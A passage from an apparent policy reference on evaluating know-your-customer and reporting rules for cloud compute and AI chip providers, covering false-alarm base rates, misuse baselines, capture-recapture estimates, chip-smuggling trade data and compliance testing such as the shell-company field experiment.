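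Investigators seem to use bank reports mostly to look up people they already suspect. Useless reports do little damage to this kind of work, because a search by name finds the right report among millions. They do more damage when officials read reports to discover something new. The reports on AI training in the 2024 proposal are therefore more vulnerable to "crying wolf" than the identity records, which investigators would mostly use to look people up.

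A government can measure use by having its database log which reports officials open and which details they rely on. When GAO asked agencies about the cash reports, about 60 percent said they rarely or never used the customer's gender and about 75 percent said the same of the industry code, yet banks still collected both. Logs can also show that a system is falling out of use. GAO (2026) found that six agencies' searches of a new register of company owners fell sharply in October 2024 and mostly stayed low until March 2026. FinCEN attributed the fall to lawsuits, programme changes and its decision to exempt about 99 percent of the companies that had been required to report.

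### Compliance and effectiveness

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, assesses countries on technical compliance and effectiveness. Under the method that FATF (2022) adopted, technical compliance means having the laws, institutions and powers that its recommendations call for. Effectiveness means how far a country achieves eleven "immediate outcomes", such as using financial intelligence in investigations and confiscating the proceeds of crime. A country with good laws can still do poorly on effectiveness. It has to demonstrate that its system works, and if it provides no evidence, assessors can only conclude that the system doesn't work.

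Critics argue that the method still doesn't measure results. Pol (2018), in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, argued that FATF calls activities and outputs "outcomes" and so misses the policy's effect on crime. Similarly, Tom Keatinge argues in *What's the Point of the Financial Action Task Force Standards?*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, that FATF's stated objective includes contributing to safety and security, but its evaluations don't assess whether countries achieve this. Some countries with excellent evaluation results remain central to global money laundering.

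FATF's own text supports the critics, since it doesn't expect assessors to evaluate that objective directly. But the criticism fits some of the eleven outcomes better than others. Prosecuting money launderers is something officials do, while preventing terrorists from raising and moving money is much closer to a result the public would care about.

An evaluation of compute rules should keep FATF's separation and add the steps it leaves out. Compliance and official activity help explain a result, but neither should count as success. A provider can have a perfect written programme and never stop an attacker, and officials can investigate every report while attacks continue from other servers.

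### Why most flagged accounts may be innocent

When misuse is rare, even a good check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its check catches 80 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The check therefore flags 800 malicious accounts and 19,980 lawful ones. Only 3.8 percent of the 20,780 flagged accounts are malicious. If the provider closed them all, it would close about 25 lawful accounts for every malicious one.

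If the check caught all 1,000 malicious accounts, the malicious share of flagged accounts would rise only to 4.8 percent. Reducing the rate of wrongful flags from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would instead raise it to 29 percent.

Alternatively, staff could review each flagged account before the provider acts. If they correctly confirm 90 percent of the flagged malicious accounts and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the flagged lawful ones, the provider would close 720 malicious accounts and 999 lawful ones, so 42 percent of the closures would be correct. At half an hour per account, the reviews would take more than 10,000 hours. The check and the review would miss 280 of the 1,000 malicious accounts.

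The same check works much better on a small group in which misuse is common. Among 1,000 customers renting large AI clusters, 50 of whom are breaking the rule, it would flag 40 violators and 19 others, so about two-thirds of the flags would be correct. This favours a high reporting threshold for AI training. Egan and Heim (2023) recommended one in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, warning that a scheme covering all AI models would collect too much information to be useful. But a high threshold would miss attackers who need only a few cheap servers.

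To learn how many malicious accounts a check misses, evaluators need to investigate a random sample of the accounts that passed, not the ones it flagged. In the first example, only about one in 4,900 of the accounts that passed would be malicious, so the sample would have to be very large or concentrate on riskier kinds of account.

### Partial success

A reporting rule can reduce harm even if no one gives up misuse. Attackers who need three days instead of three hours to replace a closed server spend less of the year attacking. Higher costs may lead attackers to drop their least profitable attacks. A company that can no longer rent a large cluster may train a smaller model, or train the same model six months later. These effects would not show up in a count of active attackers, so evaluators should also measure how long campaigns last, how many victims each one reaches and what attackers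 pay for servers.

A rule that deters nobody may still be worth having if it helps investigators stop attacks sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers start 100 campaigns a month both before and after a rule, and that identity records help investigators end each one after 20 days instead of 30. If a campaign costs its victims $2,000 a day, the rule saves them 100 × 10 × $2,000 = $2 million for each month's campaigns. It saves less if attackers do most of their damage in the first few days, or if they quickly start again elsewhere.

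Speed matters when criminals are moving stolen money. FinCEN runs a programme that alerts foreign authorities to cyber-enabled thefts. In fiscal year 2025 it received reports of $362.6 million in losses, and its partners froze $182.2 million, about half of the total. Some of that money might have been recoverable through slower channels, so the amount frozen may overstate what speed achieved.

When nobody knows the daily harm of an attack, evaluators can ask investigators how long they would wait for the information and value that time using their salaries. British researchers used this method to value company-register data at about £2,600 a year for each public-sector user, according to the Home Office. The small sample may have made this figure too high. The method measures the data's value to investigators, which may be much less than its value to victims.

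Anthony objects to counting help with existing investigations as a reason for mandatory reports. If bank data are useful mainly once there is a suspect, investigators could get the data with a warrant. This is a strong argument against sending the government reports on many lawful customers, but a weaker one against requiring providers to keep identity records, because a warrant can't recover an identity the provider never recorded. Evaluators should therefore estimate the benefits of records and reports separately, since a government could keep one requirement and drop the other.

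### Counting the costs

Evaluators should treat estimates of compliance spending with care. Egan and Heim cite a figure of $40.7 billion for US financial institutions in 2022, and Anthony cites a later one of $59 billion. Both figures come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and they cover financial-crime compliance in general, not just reports. For compute rules, evaluators should count only the staff time, software and identity checks that providers would not have paid for without the rules.

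Lost customers are harder to value. When a lawful customer moves to a foreign provider, the US provider loses revenue but its rival gains some, so the loss to the US economy is larger than the loss to the world. The customer may also pay more or get a worse service. Losing a malicious customer costs the provider money too, but the rule is meant to drive such customers away, so that lost revenue should not count as a cost to society.

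Judge and Kashyap (2024) point out that anti-money-laundering rules can also restrict access to financial services and infringe civil liberties, often in ways that people don't notice. For compute rules, evaluators could count the lawful customers whose details reach a government database, the searches that officials make without an open case, and any leaks. The design of the rule affects these harms. Egan and Heim would base the threshold on chip-hours because providers already record them for billing and wouldn't need to inspect customers' code or data.

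Evaluators should count wrongful refusals even if the customer eventually gets the service. The number of successful appeals will understate the total, because many people will go to another provider instead of appealing. Evaluators can have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of refusals and find out how long each lawful applicant went without service.

Dividing the added cost by the misuse prevented makes policies easier to compare. In the invented example at the start of this reference, total misuse fell by 15 campaigns a month, or 180 a year. If the rule had caused the whole fall and cost $36 million a year, each prevented campaign would have cost $200,000. That would be worth paying if a typical campaign does $1 million of damage, but not if it does $50,000. Privacy losses and wrongful refusals are hard to price, so it is better to set limits on them than to convert them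 into dollars.

### Sample criteria for keeping, changing or ending a rule

The criteria below are for a customer identification rule aimed at cyberattacks. All the percentages are invented. A government would choose its own and publish them before the rule starts, so that nobody can change them after seeing the results.

| Measure | Target or limit |
|---|---|
| Compliance | Providers complete at least 90 percent of required checks correctly |
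| Use of records | At least 30 percent of the records that investigators request lead to a real person |
| Total misuse | At least 10 percent lower than it would have been without the rule |
| Speed | Investigators end attacks at least 25 percent sooner than they would have without the rule |
| Wrongful refusals | Providers refuse no more than one in 1,000 lawful applicants |
| Privacy | Officials link every search of customer records to an open case |
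| Cost | The rule costs less than the harm it prevents |

The government would then act as follows:

- **Keep the rule** if it meets the target for total misuse or for speed and stays within the limits on refusals, privacy and cost.
- **Change the rule** if it meets one of those two targets but exceeds a limit. Also change it if it misses both targets because providers didn't comply or because the records were of little use to investigators. Officials may be able to correct these faults with better guidance, inspections or a different threshold.
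- **End the rule** if providers complied and the records were useful, but neither total misuse nor speed reached its target. End it too if a changed version still exceeds a limit at the next review.

The November 2026 chip rule would need its own target for misuse.

The data may be too imprecise to show whether the rule met its targets. Under FATF's approach, the government would have to show that the rule works, and a rule without evidence of success would count as ineffective. Using that standard at the first review could end a useful rule whose effect was hard to detect. A reasonable compromise is to extend the rule once, pay for better data, and end it if the next review is also inconclusive.

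## Recording misuse before the rule starts

A target such as a 10 percent fall in total misuse means little unless someone has measured misuse beforehand. NSTAC found that nobody has done this for attacks run from rented servers. A government planning a rule therefore has to build a baseline from records that providers, security firms, police and victims keep for other purposes.

### Sources and their blind spots

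No single record covers total misuse. The table lists eight that are worth collecting.

| Source | What to record | Who controls access | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse complaints | Separate complaints, the activity alleged, share that the provider confirms | Providers; security firms keep copies of their own complaints | One noisy attacker can draw thousands of complaints and a careful one none |
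| Closed accounts | Reason for closing, age of the account, hours until the same person returns | Providers | Covers only abuse that providers find |
| Reseller sales | Servers rented to each reseller, complaints about them, number of end customers | Providers for the first two, resellers for the third | Providers can't see who rents from the reseller |
| Malicious addresses | Internet addresses that attack others, grouped by network | Security firms and volunteer groups, some of which charge | An attack through a hijacked home router appears under a telephone company |
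| Decoy servers | Attacks a day on each decoy, with network and method | The evaluator | Attackers who choose their victims carefully rarely touch a decoy |
| Legal requests | Requests for customer records, suspected offence, whether a real person turns up | Police and providers; courts keep some requests secret | The number depends on investigators' staffing and priorities |
| Incident reports | Date the break-in began, date of discovery, losses, origin of the attack | National cyber agencies, insurers, firms that investigate breaches | Victims overlook some break-ins and conceal others |
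| Rental volumes | Chips and chip-hours per customer, in size bands | Providers | Shows how much a customer rents but not why |

Decoy servers, often called honeypots, have no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to one is probably looking for victims. Evaluators can run them without anyone's permission. If they keep the number, location and software of the decoys constant, providers' efforts to find abuse won't affect the count. The advantage of address lists is that they include hosts that the rule doesn't apply to, where displaced attackers would appear.

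To measure how fast attackers replace closed accounts, a provider has to recognise the same person under a new name, for example when a payment card, a device or a piece of malware reappears. It will miss anyone who moves to a rival provider. Providers could detect some of those moves without exchanging customer records if each used a shared secret key to turn its card and device details into scrambled codes, and an independent body matched the codes. Analysts should also keep accounts with no observed replacement in the data. If a rule led half of attackers to give up, the average replacement time might not change, because it covers only those who return.

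Resellers leave a particularly large gap. RedVDS, which rented virtual computers to criminals, owned no data centres. Microsoft traced its machines to at least five hosting companies in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands. According to its terms of service, RedVDS kept no activity logs. Each host presumably saw one or a few customers renting many servers, and could not see who used them. If the hosts had closed their RedVDS accounts, the count of closed accounts would have risen by only a handful, however many criminals lost their servers. Evaluators should therefore record complaints per server for each reseller, which providers can supply even without the reseller's customer list.

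Records of rental volume need narrow bands around any reporting threshold. The November 2026 chip rule applies from about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, so a band of 500 to 1,000 chips would hide a customer that cut its contract from 900 to 700.

#### How long to collect

Two full years of records is a sensible minimum, because each calendar month then appears twice. Misuse can change sharply from month to month for reasons unrelated to the rule. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* reports that attacks using the phishing service Tycoon2FA fell 54 percent in January 2026, rose 44 percent in February and fell 15 percent in March. With December set at 100, the monthly levels were 46, 66 and 56. A rule that began on 1 February would appear to have increased these attacks by 44 percent compared with January, or to have cut them by a third compared with December. Microsoft thinks the post-holiday lull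 may explain part of the January fall, and its own action against RedVDS, which many Tycoon2FA customers used, may explain some of the rest. Evaluators should keep a dated list of police and company actions like this one alongside the data.

Late discovery is a separate problem because it makes counts for the most recent months too low. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes one group of intruders who went unnoticed for at least 18 months and another who kept their access for more than two years. The count of break-ins for the months just before a rule will therefore keep rising long after the rule starts. One remedy is to count only break-ins discovered within, say, six months of their start, and to apply the same limit before and after the rule.

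Providers delete many logs after a few months, so a government that wants two years of history has to ask them early to keep the logs. It should also agree with them on terms of access before the rule becomes final, because a provider's lawyers will have more reason to refuse once the provider faces penalties for what its records show.

### What cloud providers' threat reports count

Large cloud companies regularly publish figures on attacks, but these mostly describe attacks against customers rather than the misuse by customers that a baseline would need to measure. Google Cloud's report on the second half of 2025 mainly covers how intruders broke into customers' systems. On Google's own cloud, software flaws accounted for 44.5 percent of break-ins, up from 2.9 percent in the first half of the year, while weak or missing login details fell from 47.1 to 27.2 percent. These figures don't include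 someone who rents a Google server and uses it to attack a hospital. The closest statistic is that intruders took over a victim's cloud services to attack others in 5 percent of the cases Google's investigators handled across all clouds.

An evaluator should also ask for counts, because percentages don't show whether the number of break-ins rose or fell. Google publishes no counts here, and it notes that the data cover only a subset of the activity it observed. The percentages are consistent with totals as small as 34 break-ins in the first half of 2025 and 81 in the second. At those totals, break-ins through weak login details would have risen from 16 to 22 even though their share fell by two-fifths.

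Microsoft's numbers are larger but no more useful for this purpose. Its annual *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2026) lists 165 trillion security signals, 5.2 billion screened emails and 4.7 million newly blocked malware files a day. These figures grow with Microsoft's customer base and the sensitivity of its filters. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* comes closer to measuring account abuse. It reports that Microsoft blocked about 1.6 million automated sign-up attempts an hour between April 2024 and April 2025. That is about 14 billion attempts in a year, more than the number of people alive, so the figure is almost no guide to how many actors were behind them. In the same year, Microsoft rejected 49,000 fraudulent applications to become a business partner. This number is relevant to the reseller gap because partners can resell Microsoft's services, but it leaves out the fraudulent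 partners that Microsoft accepted.

Firms that investigate breaches see attacks on many cloud providers' customers, so their data depends less on any one provider. But they miss breaches that neither the victim nor an outsider notices. Victims were the first to detect the intrusion in only 52 percent of the breaches that Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, investigated in 2025.

### Why reported misuse can rise while real misuse falls

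A reporting rule gives providers reasons to look harder for abuse, and its identity checks give them more information to find it. The rule therefore changes how much misuse providers detect as well as how much occurs. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 malicious accounts are active before the rule and providers find 30 percent of them, or 300. A year later, only 800 are active, but providers find 60 percent, or 480. Recorded misuse has risen by 60 percent even though actual misuse has fallen by 20 percent.

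Heavier penalties could also make more providers afraid to look for abuse, in which case recorded misuse would fall even if attackers carried on as before.

The definition of misuse can also change. After a customer identification rule starts, providers will close accounts whose owners never completed the checks, many of them lawful customers who lost patience. If providers record these closures as abuse, the count will jump on the first day. Evaluators should write the definition before the rule starts and keep to it. It might cover accounts that the provider has confirmed were used to attack another system, or that held malware or stolen data, with failed identity checks counted separately.

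Staff may apply the same wording more strictly or more loosely over time. To test this, evaluators can mix case files from before and after the rule, remove the dates, and ask the same reviewers to judge them all. If reviewers confirm 90 percent of older closures but only 60 percent of newer ones, providers have started closing accounts on weaker evidence.

The best protection is data that the rule can't directly affect, such as attacks on decoy servers, surveys of victims, and address lists from security firms. In the example above, attacks on decoys would fall by about a fifth if the average account stayed as active as before. A fall in these attacks, together with a rise in providers' counts, would suggest that detection had improved.

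### Estimating the accounts that nobody has found

Evaluators can use two incomplete lists of accounts to estimate the total, including accounts on neither list. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

In a hypothetical case, providers close 400 malicious accounts in a month. That same month, 300 accounts at those providers attack decoy servers. The decoys record only internet addresses, so the providers have to match each address and time to an account. They find 60 accounts on both lists.

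The second list thus contains 60 of the 400 accounts on the first, or 15 percent. If it also contains 15 percent of all malicious accounts, the total is 300 / 0.15 = 2,000. This simple calculation tends to be too high when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use a version by Douglas Chapman. With *a* and *b* for the lengths of the lists and *m* for the overlap, the estimate is

*N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = (401 × 301) / 61 − 1 ≈ 1,978

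or about 1,980. The lists together name 640 different accounts, so about 1,340 are on neither. The usual formula for the sampling error gives a 95 percent range of roughly 1,570 to 2,380. A 10 percent fall in misuse would be hard to detect with lists this short.

That range allows only for chance. The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- **The population stays the same during the period.** Malicious accounts open and close constantly, so the period should be short.
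- **Matching is accurate.** If the providers missed 15 of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise to about 2,620.
- **Every entry is malicious.** Lawful accounts on either list inflate the total.
- **The lists are independent.** An account's presence on one list must not make it more or less likely to appear on the other.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because some attackers are noisier than others. Suppose there are 2,000 malicious accounts, 500 noisy and 1,500 quiet. Providers close 300 of the noisy ones and 100 of the quiet ones. The decoys record 240 noisy accounts and 60 quiet ones. The lists again contain 400 and 300 accounts, but if they are independent within each group, they share about 144 noisy accounts and four quiet ones. With an overlap of 148, Chapman's formula gives about 810, less than half the true number. Applying the simple formula to each group separately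 gives the correct totals of 500 and 1,500, but an overlap of four is too small to rely on in practice.

The estimate can also be too high. If a provider closes accounts within hours of their opening, those accounts never reach a decoy, and the overlap between the lists is too small. A third list, such as complaints from victims, helps to show which pairs of lists depend on each other, though it can't reveal accounts that could never appear on any of the three.

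Evaluators could still trust the change from one year to the next if the bias stayed constant, but a rule may alter it. If providers began to use the decoy data to decide which accounts to close, the overlap might grow from 60 to 75 with no change in misuse. The estimate would then fall from 1,978 to 1,587, or by 20 percent, which is twice the sample target in the previous section. Evaluators should therefore withhold at least one list from providers until the evaluation ends.

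### The rush for chips in November 2026

Even accurate records can produce a misleading baseline if customers react before the rule starts. For example, Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing capacity outside China before Washington's chip rule restricted it. AsiaOne republished the full report as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

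The Reuters report relies on three unnamed people, who said that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to secure overseas capacity, and that some companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving it. Smaller AI laboratories were considering similar steps, including approaching large providers in South-East Asia. The report gives no volumes and mentions no signed contracts. It is good evidence that companies wanted to act early, but weak evidence of how much capacity they obtained.

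A week before the rule arrived, the companies were also reacting to a bill. According to Reuters's sources, they feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help the Remote Access Security Act, which was awaiting action in the Senate. At about the same time, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* was spreading news of the rule. The rule was public by 16 November, when *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) appeared, and in force on 19 November. Nobody can say how much of any rush came from the bill and how much from the rule, but either would make November unusual, so the distinction hardly matters for the baseline.

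An invented example shows how large the error could be. Chinese companies normally sign contracts for 100,000 overseas chips a month. In November they sign for 140,000, and in each of the next four months for 90,000. The rule seems to have cut new contracts by 36 percent if those four months are compared with November, but by only 10 percent if they are compared with a normal month. In fact, the rule had no effect on the five-month total, which was the usual 500,000 chips. The companies had only signed for 40,000 of them earlier than they otherwise would have.

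Customers may rush to rent chips before a reporting rule starts, so evaluators should total the rentals across the months before and after the start date, as well as compare the two periods. They should also record each contract's signing date, start date and chip-hours delivered, because a company that reserves chips in a hurry may not use them all. Even if none of these rentals is misuse, the rush distorts the record of customer behaviour, which the evaluation also needs.

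Illegal trade may have been affected too. Two Reuters sources said that traders in China's grey market had begun stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips because buyers expected a crackdown on smuggling. A smuggling baseline from the same month would be too high for the same reason.

#### Choosing an earlier window

To find a cleaner period, evaluators can list the dates on which customers could have learnt that restrictions were coming. For the chip rule, these include the House vote in January 2026 and a CNBC article of 19 August about efforts to close the remote-access gap. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises the article. The Information's phrase "long-awaited" suggests well-informed customers had expected a rule for some time. A window that ends in December 2025 avoids all the listed dates.

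An early baseline window misses later growth, and the market was growing fast. Bot Mutiny cites an August 2026 count of 31 planned data centres of at least 100 megawatts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, compared with two already there. Rentals in late 2026 would probably have far exceeded those of 2025 even without the rule. Evaluators could reasonably estimate the trend from 2024 and 2025, check it against February to July 2026, and leave August to November out of the baseline. If the February to July figures are well above the trend, customers may have started to react to the House vote, or the market may simply have grown faster. Evaluators should name their preferred window before they see any data from after the rule, and publish the result for each window.

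The 2024 proposal on customer identification is unfinished, so evaluators can still record misuse before any rule starts. Attackers have little reason to change their habits for a rule that may never take effect, so records collected from now until a final rule looks likely are probably usable.

### What trade statistics show about diverted chips

Companies that lose access to rented chips may buy smuggled ones, so a baseline for the chip rule should cover smuggling too. Smugglers leave few records, but customs data may contain traces. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) use such data to argue that large numbers of restricted chips reach China. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry.

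Their first piece of evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records imports by country of origin, where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. When a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then on to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan.

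The mismatch therefore shows that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries. It doesn't show that anyone broke the law, because ordinary servers that need no licence create the same gap when they take that route. The size of the ratio also reveals little, because it depends on direct shipments too. If, hypothetically, Taiwan shipped $10 million of servers directly and $740 million through Malaysia, the ratio would be 75. If direct shipments doubled, it would fall to 38, even though indirect trade hadn't changed.

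The second piece of evidence, the price per unit, is stronger. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that the customs category includes ordinary servers, but goods arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average rose steeply in 2026. If ordinary servers cost $20,000 and AI servers $500,000, an average of $400,000 means that about 79 percent of the units are AI servers. If the AI systems are instead whole racks at $3 million each, they make up only 13 percent of the units. In both cases, AI equipment accounts for more than 95 percent of the value. It is therefore fairly safe to infer that most of the money pays for AI hardware, but not to estimate the number of chips.

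Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of this equipment may have entered China legally, because the United States considers licences for some advanced chips, and customs data don't record which shipments were licensed. The authors call their public sources "infallible", which is too strong for declared values in a mixed category, and their firm profits from interest in the subject. But their argument is easier to check than most claims about smuggling because it relies on official figures that anyone can download.

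A larger limitation of trade data for evaluating the November rule is that they miss remote rental. If a Chinese company uses a chip in Malaysia over a network, the chip doesn't appear in China's imports. Nanos and colleagues exclude remote rental from their figures. The same applies to Chinese-run data centres in the United States. Customs data can help show whether companies switch from renting to smuggling, but not whether they rent less.

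To prepare for that comparison, evaluators should save several years of monthly figures from both sides, with values and units, because customs authorities revise old data. They should calculate the same mismatch for unrestricted goods that travel the same routes, such as laptops. If the mismatch later grows for servers but not for laptops, a general shift in shipping routes is an unlikely explanation. As a further check, evaluators could compare Malaysia's imports of AI servers with the capacity of its working data centres.

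### AI-assisted attacks as a background trend

Attacks were also changing when the chip rule arrived. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers had taken up software for testing a network's defences in which AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. They ran it with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The weaknesses were old, but the agents found them faster and at lower cost. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had described a similar escalation eight days earlier.

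The NCSC did not quantify the increase, so nobody can subtract it from other data. The increase could easily affect a simple before-and-after comparison more than any rule would. If there were 100 attacks a month before an identification rule, and AI tools would have raised the number to 150 a month a year later, a rule that prevented 30 a month would leave 120. A critic would see a 20 percent rise and call the rule a failure, although it prevented one attack in five. Estimating the 150 requires a comparison group of providers or activities that are outside the rule but face the same trend.

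A period that seems quiet may still be a poor baseline, because trends become visible late. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that when the NCSC launched its annual report on 3 November, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in step with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the agency dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. An evaluator who had picked September and October as normal months would have been wrong and had no way of knowing it.

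The new tools also affect the data sources unequally. They search exhaustively and noisily, which the NCSC says makes them easy to detect. Decoy servers and address lists will therefore show a steep increase, while successful break-ins may rise much less. Evaluators should record attempts and successful break-ins separately, and note the attack software where they can identify it. They should also ask where the AI model ran, because an attacker who buys model access from an illegal reseller may need few rented servers, and a count of server accounts would miss most of that activity.

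The NCSC expects that later versions may become stealthier. If they do, recorded attacks could fall while actual attacks continued, and a rule that happened to start then would appear to have worked.

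## Checking that providers follow the rule

If misuse does not fall after a rule starts, either providers did not apply the rule or they applied it and it did not work. Stricter enforcement can help in the first case but only adds costs in the second. Attack figures look the same in both cases, so evaluators need to measure compliance before they estimate effects.

A rule also achieves less when providers don't follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that proper identity checks would stop 30 percent of malicious accounts, but the providers hosting 60 percent of those accounts skip the checks. The rule then stops at most 12 percent, and fewer if people who are turned away open accounts at the providers that skip them. An evaluator who saw this result and assumed full compliance would greatly underestimate how well identity checks work.

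The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 chip rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership by persons in the listed countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule leaves open how officials will measure enforcement success. Before counting compliant firms, evaluators would have to define "robust" as a list of steps, such as identifying the owners, screening them against government lists and recording how staff resolved any warning signs.

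### What each method can detect

| Method | What it can detect | How a provider's behaviour can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Firms that have no programme or admit to gaps | The firm describes procedures that its staff don't follow |
| Document inspection | Missing procedures and incomplete customer files | Staff complete the files just before a scheduled visit |
| Data audit | Customers whom the provider should have identified or reported but didn't | The provider leaves accounts out of the data it hands over |
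| Authorised test purchase | What staff and software do when a new customer applies | The provider is stricter while it expects tests |

Self-certification is the cheapest method, and the 2024 proposal relied on it for its yearly certifications. Firms that make DNA to order screen orders and customers to avoid supplying material for dangerous pathogens, and the US government let them attest to their own compliance. *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this left gaps and calls for outside audits and tests under realistic pressure. Mackelprang (2025), in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, would keep self-declaration for customer screening but add stress tests, and would have outside assessors examine the screening of DNA sequences. This split is sensible because an assessor can run a fixed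 set of sequences through a firm's software, while judging a customer takes discretion.

Document inspection goes further, but an inspector sees only the files that exist. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose auditing exporters' customer checks but note this weakness. The exporter decides which customers have crossed the reporting threshold, so a firm that wants to avoid scrutiny can leave some out. Avellar and Grunewald suggest matching the files against licences and shipment records to look for customers with no file.

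On-site inspection doesn't guarantee an accurate result either. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme included deceiving inspectors about equipment that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald still rate on-site inspection as highly effective and audits of customer checks as moderately effective, but they base these ratings on judgement rather than tests.

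Data audits compare what a provider reported with what its systems recorded. Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud providers calculate how much computing each customer used and submit the totals, with supporting billing and usage records, to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors. For each customer, the provider would calculate:

operations = peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

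Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, the total is about 1.04 × 10^24 operations. If the provider assumes 30 percent instead, the total drops to 7.8 × 10^23, below a hypothetical reporting threshold of 10^24. The regulator should therefore set a default utilisation figure for cases where nobody has measured it. The November chip rule avoids the problem because its threshold is based on the chips' rated capacity, not their use.

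Only a test purchase shows how a provider treats a customer it believes to be real. Test purchases work best for cheap servers, which anyone can order online. A tester can't easily rent hundreds of advanced chips, because those contracts are negotiated and involve large sums. Evaluators of the chip rule would therefore have to rely more on data audits, and could take test enquiries only as far as a price quote.

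### The shell-company experiment

The largest test of this kind involved firms that form companies. Criminals use shell companies, which are legal entities with no real business, to hide who owns money. The international standard set by FATF requires that authorities be able to find the real owners, which in practice depends on these firms asking customers for identification. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether they do. In 2010 and 2011 they posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and what documents the firm required.

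The researchers assigned the customer profiles to firms at random. The control profile described a customer from a small, rich country with little corruption. Other profiles signalled a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the rules or penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality. Because assignment was random, differences in the answers beyond chance variation must come from the profiles. Two people independently classified every reply, and a senior researcher settled disagreements.

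Of the firms that replied, 48 percent fell short of the standard, which the researchers interpreted as requiring a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID. This includes the 22 percent that asked for no identification. The table gives the results for the international sample, which included only a few US firms. The last column is calculated from the published counts and excludes firms that did not reply.

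| Customer profile | Enquiries | No identification required | Certified identification required | No reply | Certified identification, share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (control) | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% | 34% |
| Mentions the FATF rule | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% | 33% |
| Mentions penalties | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% | 32% |
| Offers extra money | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% | 28% |
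| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% | 37% |

Firms were supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but they offered untraceable companies to corruption-risk customers as often as to the control group. They made these offers less often to terrorism-risk customers. Telling firms about the rule made no clear difference. In a separate US sample, mentioning enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service reduced offers without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 percent of enquiries. Firms may therefore respond more to an enforcer they know.

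Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, called it alarming that corruption risk also lowered compliance. The last column suggests a milder reading, because the firms that answered the risky customers asked for certified documents about as often as before. Fewer firms answered these customers, which lowers every other percentage in the row. This comparison is not fully randomised, because the customer's profile influenced which firms replied. Evaluators of compute rules should publish compliance as a percentage of all approaches and as a percentage of replies, and choose the main measure in advance.

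It is hard to tell why a firm doesn't reply. The researchers sent a harmless follow-up to firms that had never replied, and more than 90 percent ignored that too, so most of the non-replies had nothing to do with risk. But the share of enquiries that got no reply was 13 percentage points higher for the terrorism profile than for the control, which suggests that some firms screen customers by not answering.

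The researchers also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach before one offered an untraceable company. The average was about 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. Allred, Findley and colleagues, in *Anonymous shell companies*, likewise found that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were less compliant than those in developing countries. This measure is useful for compute rules because it shows how much effort an attacker needs to evade them. If 90 percent of providers check properly, an attacker who chooses at random needs ten attempts on average, which may take an afternoon.

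The experiment has several limits. No complete register of these firms existed, so the researchers found them through web searches. Many countries did not regulate the firms, so some that fell short of the international standard were breaking no local law. The researchers recorded what firms said they would require but did not go on to buy a company, so some firms might have asked for documents later or waived those they had asked for.

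#### Repeating the test after rules change

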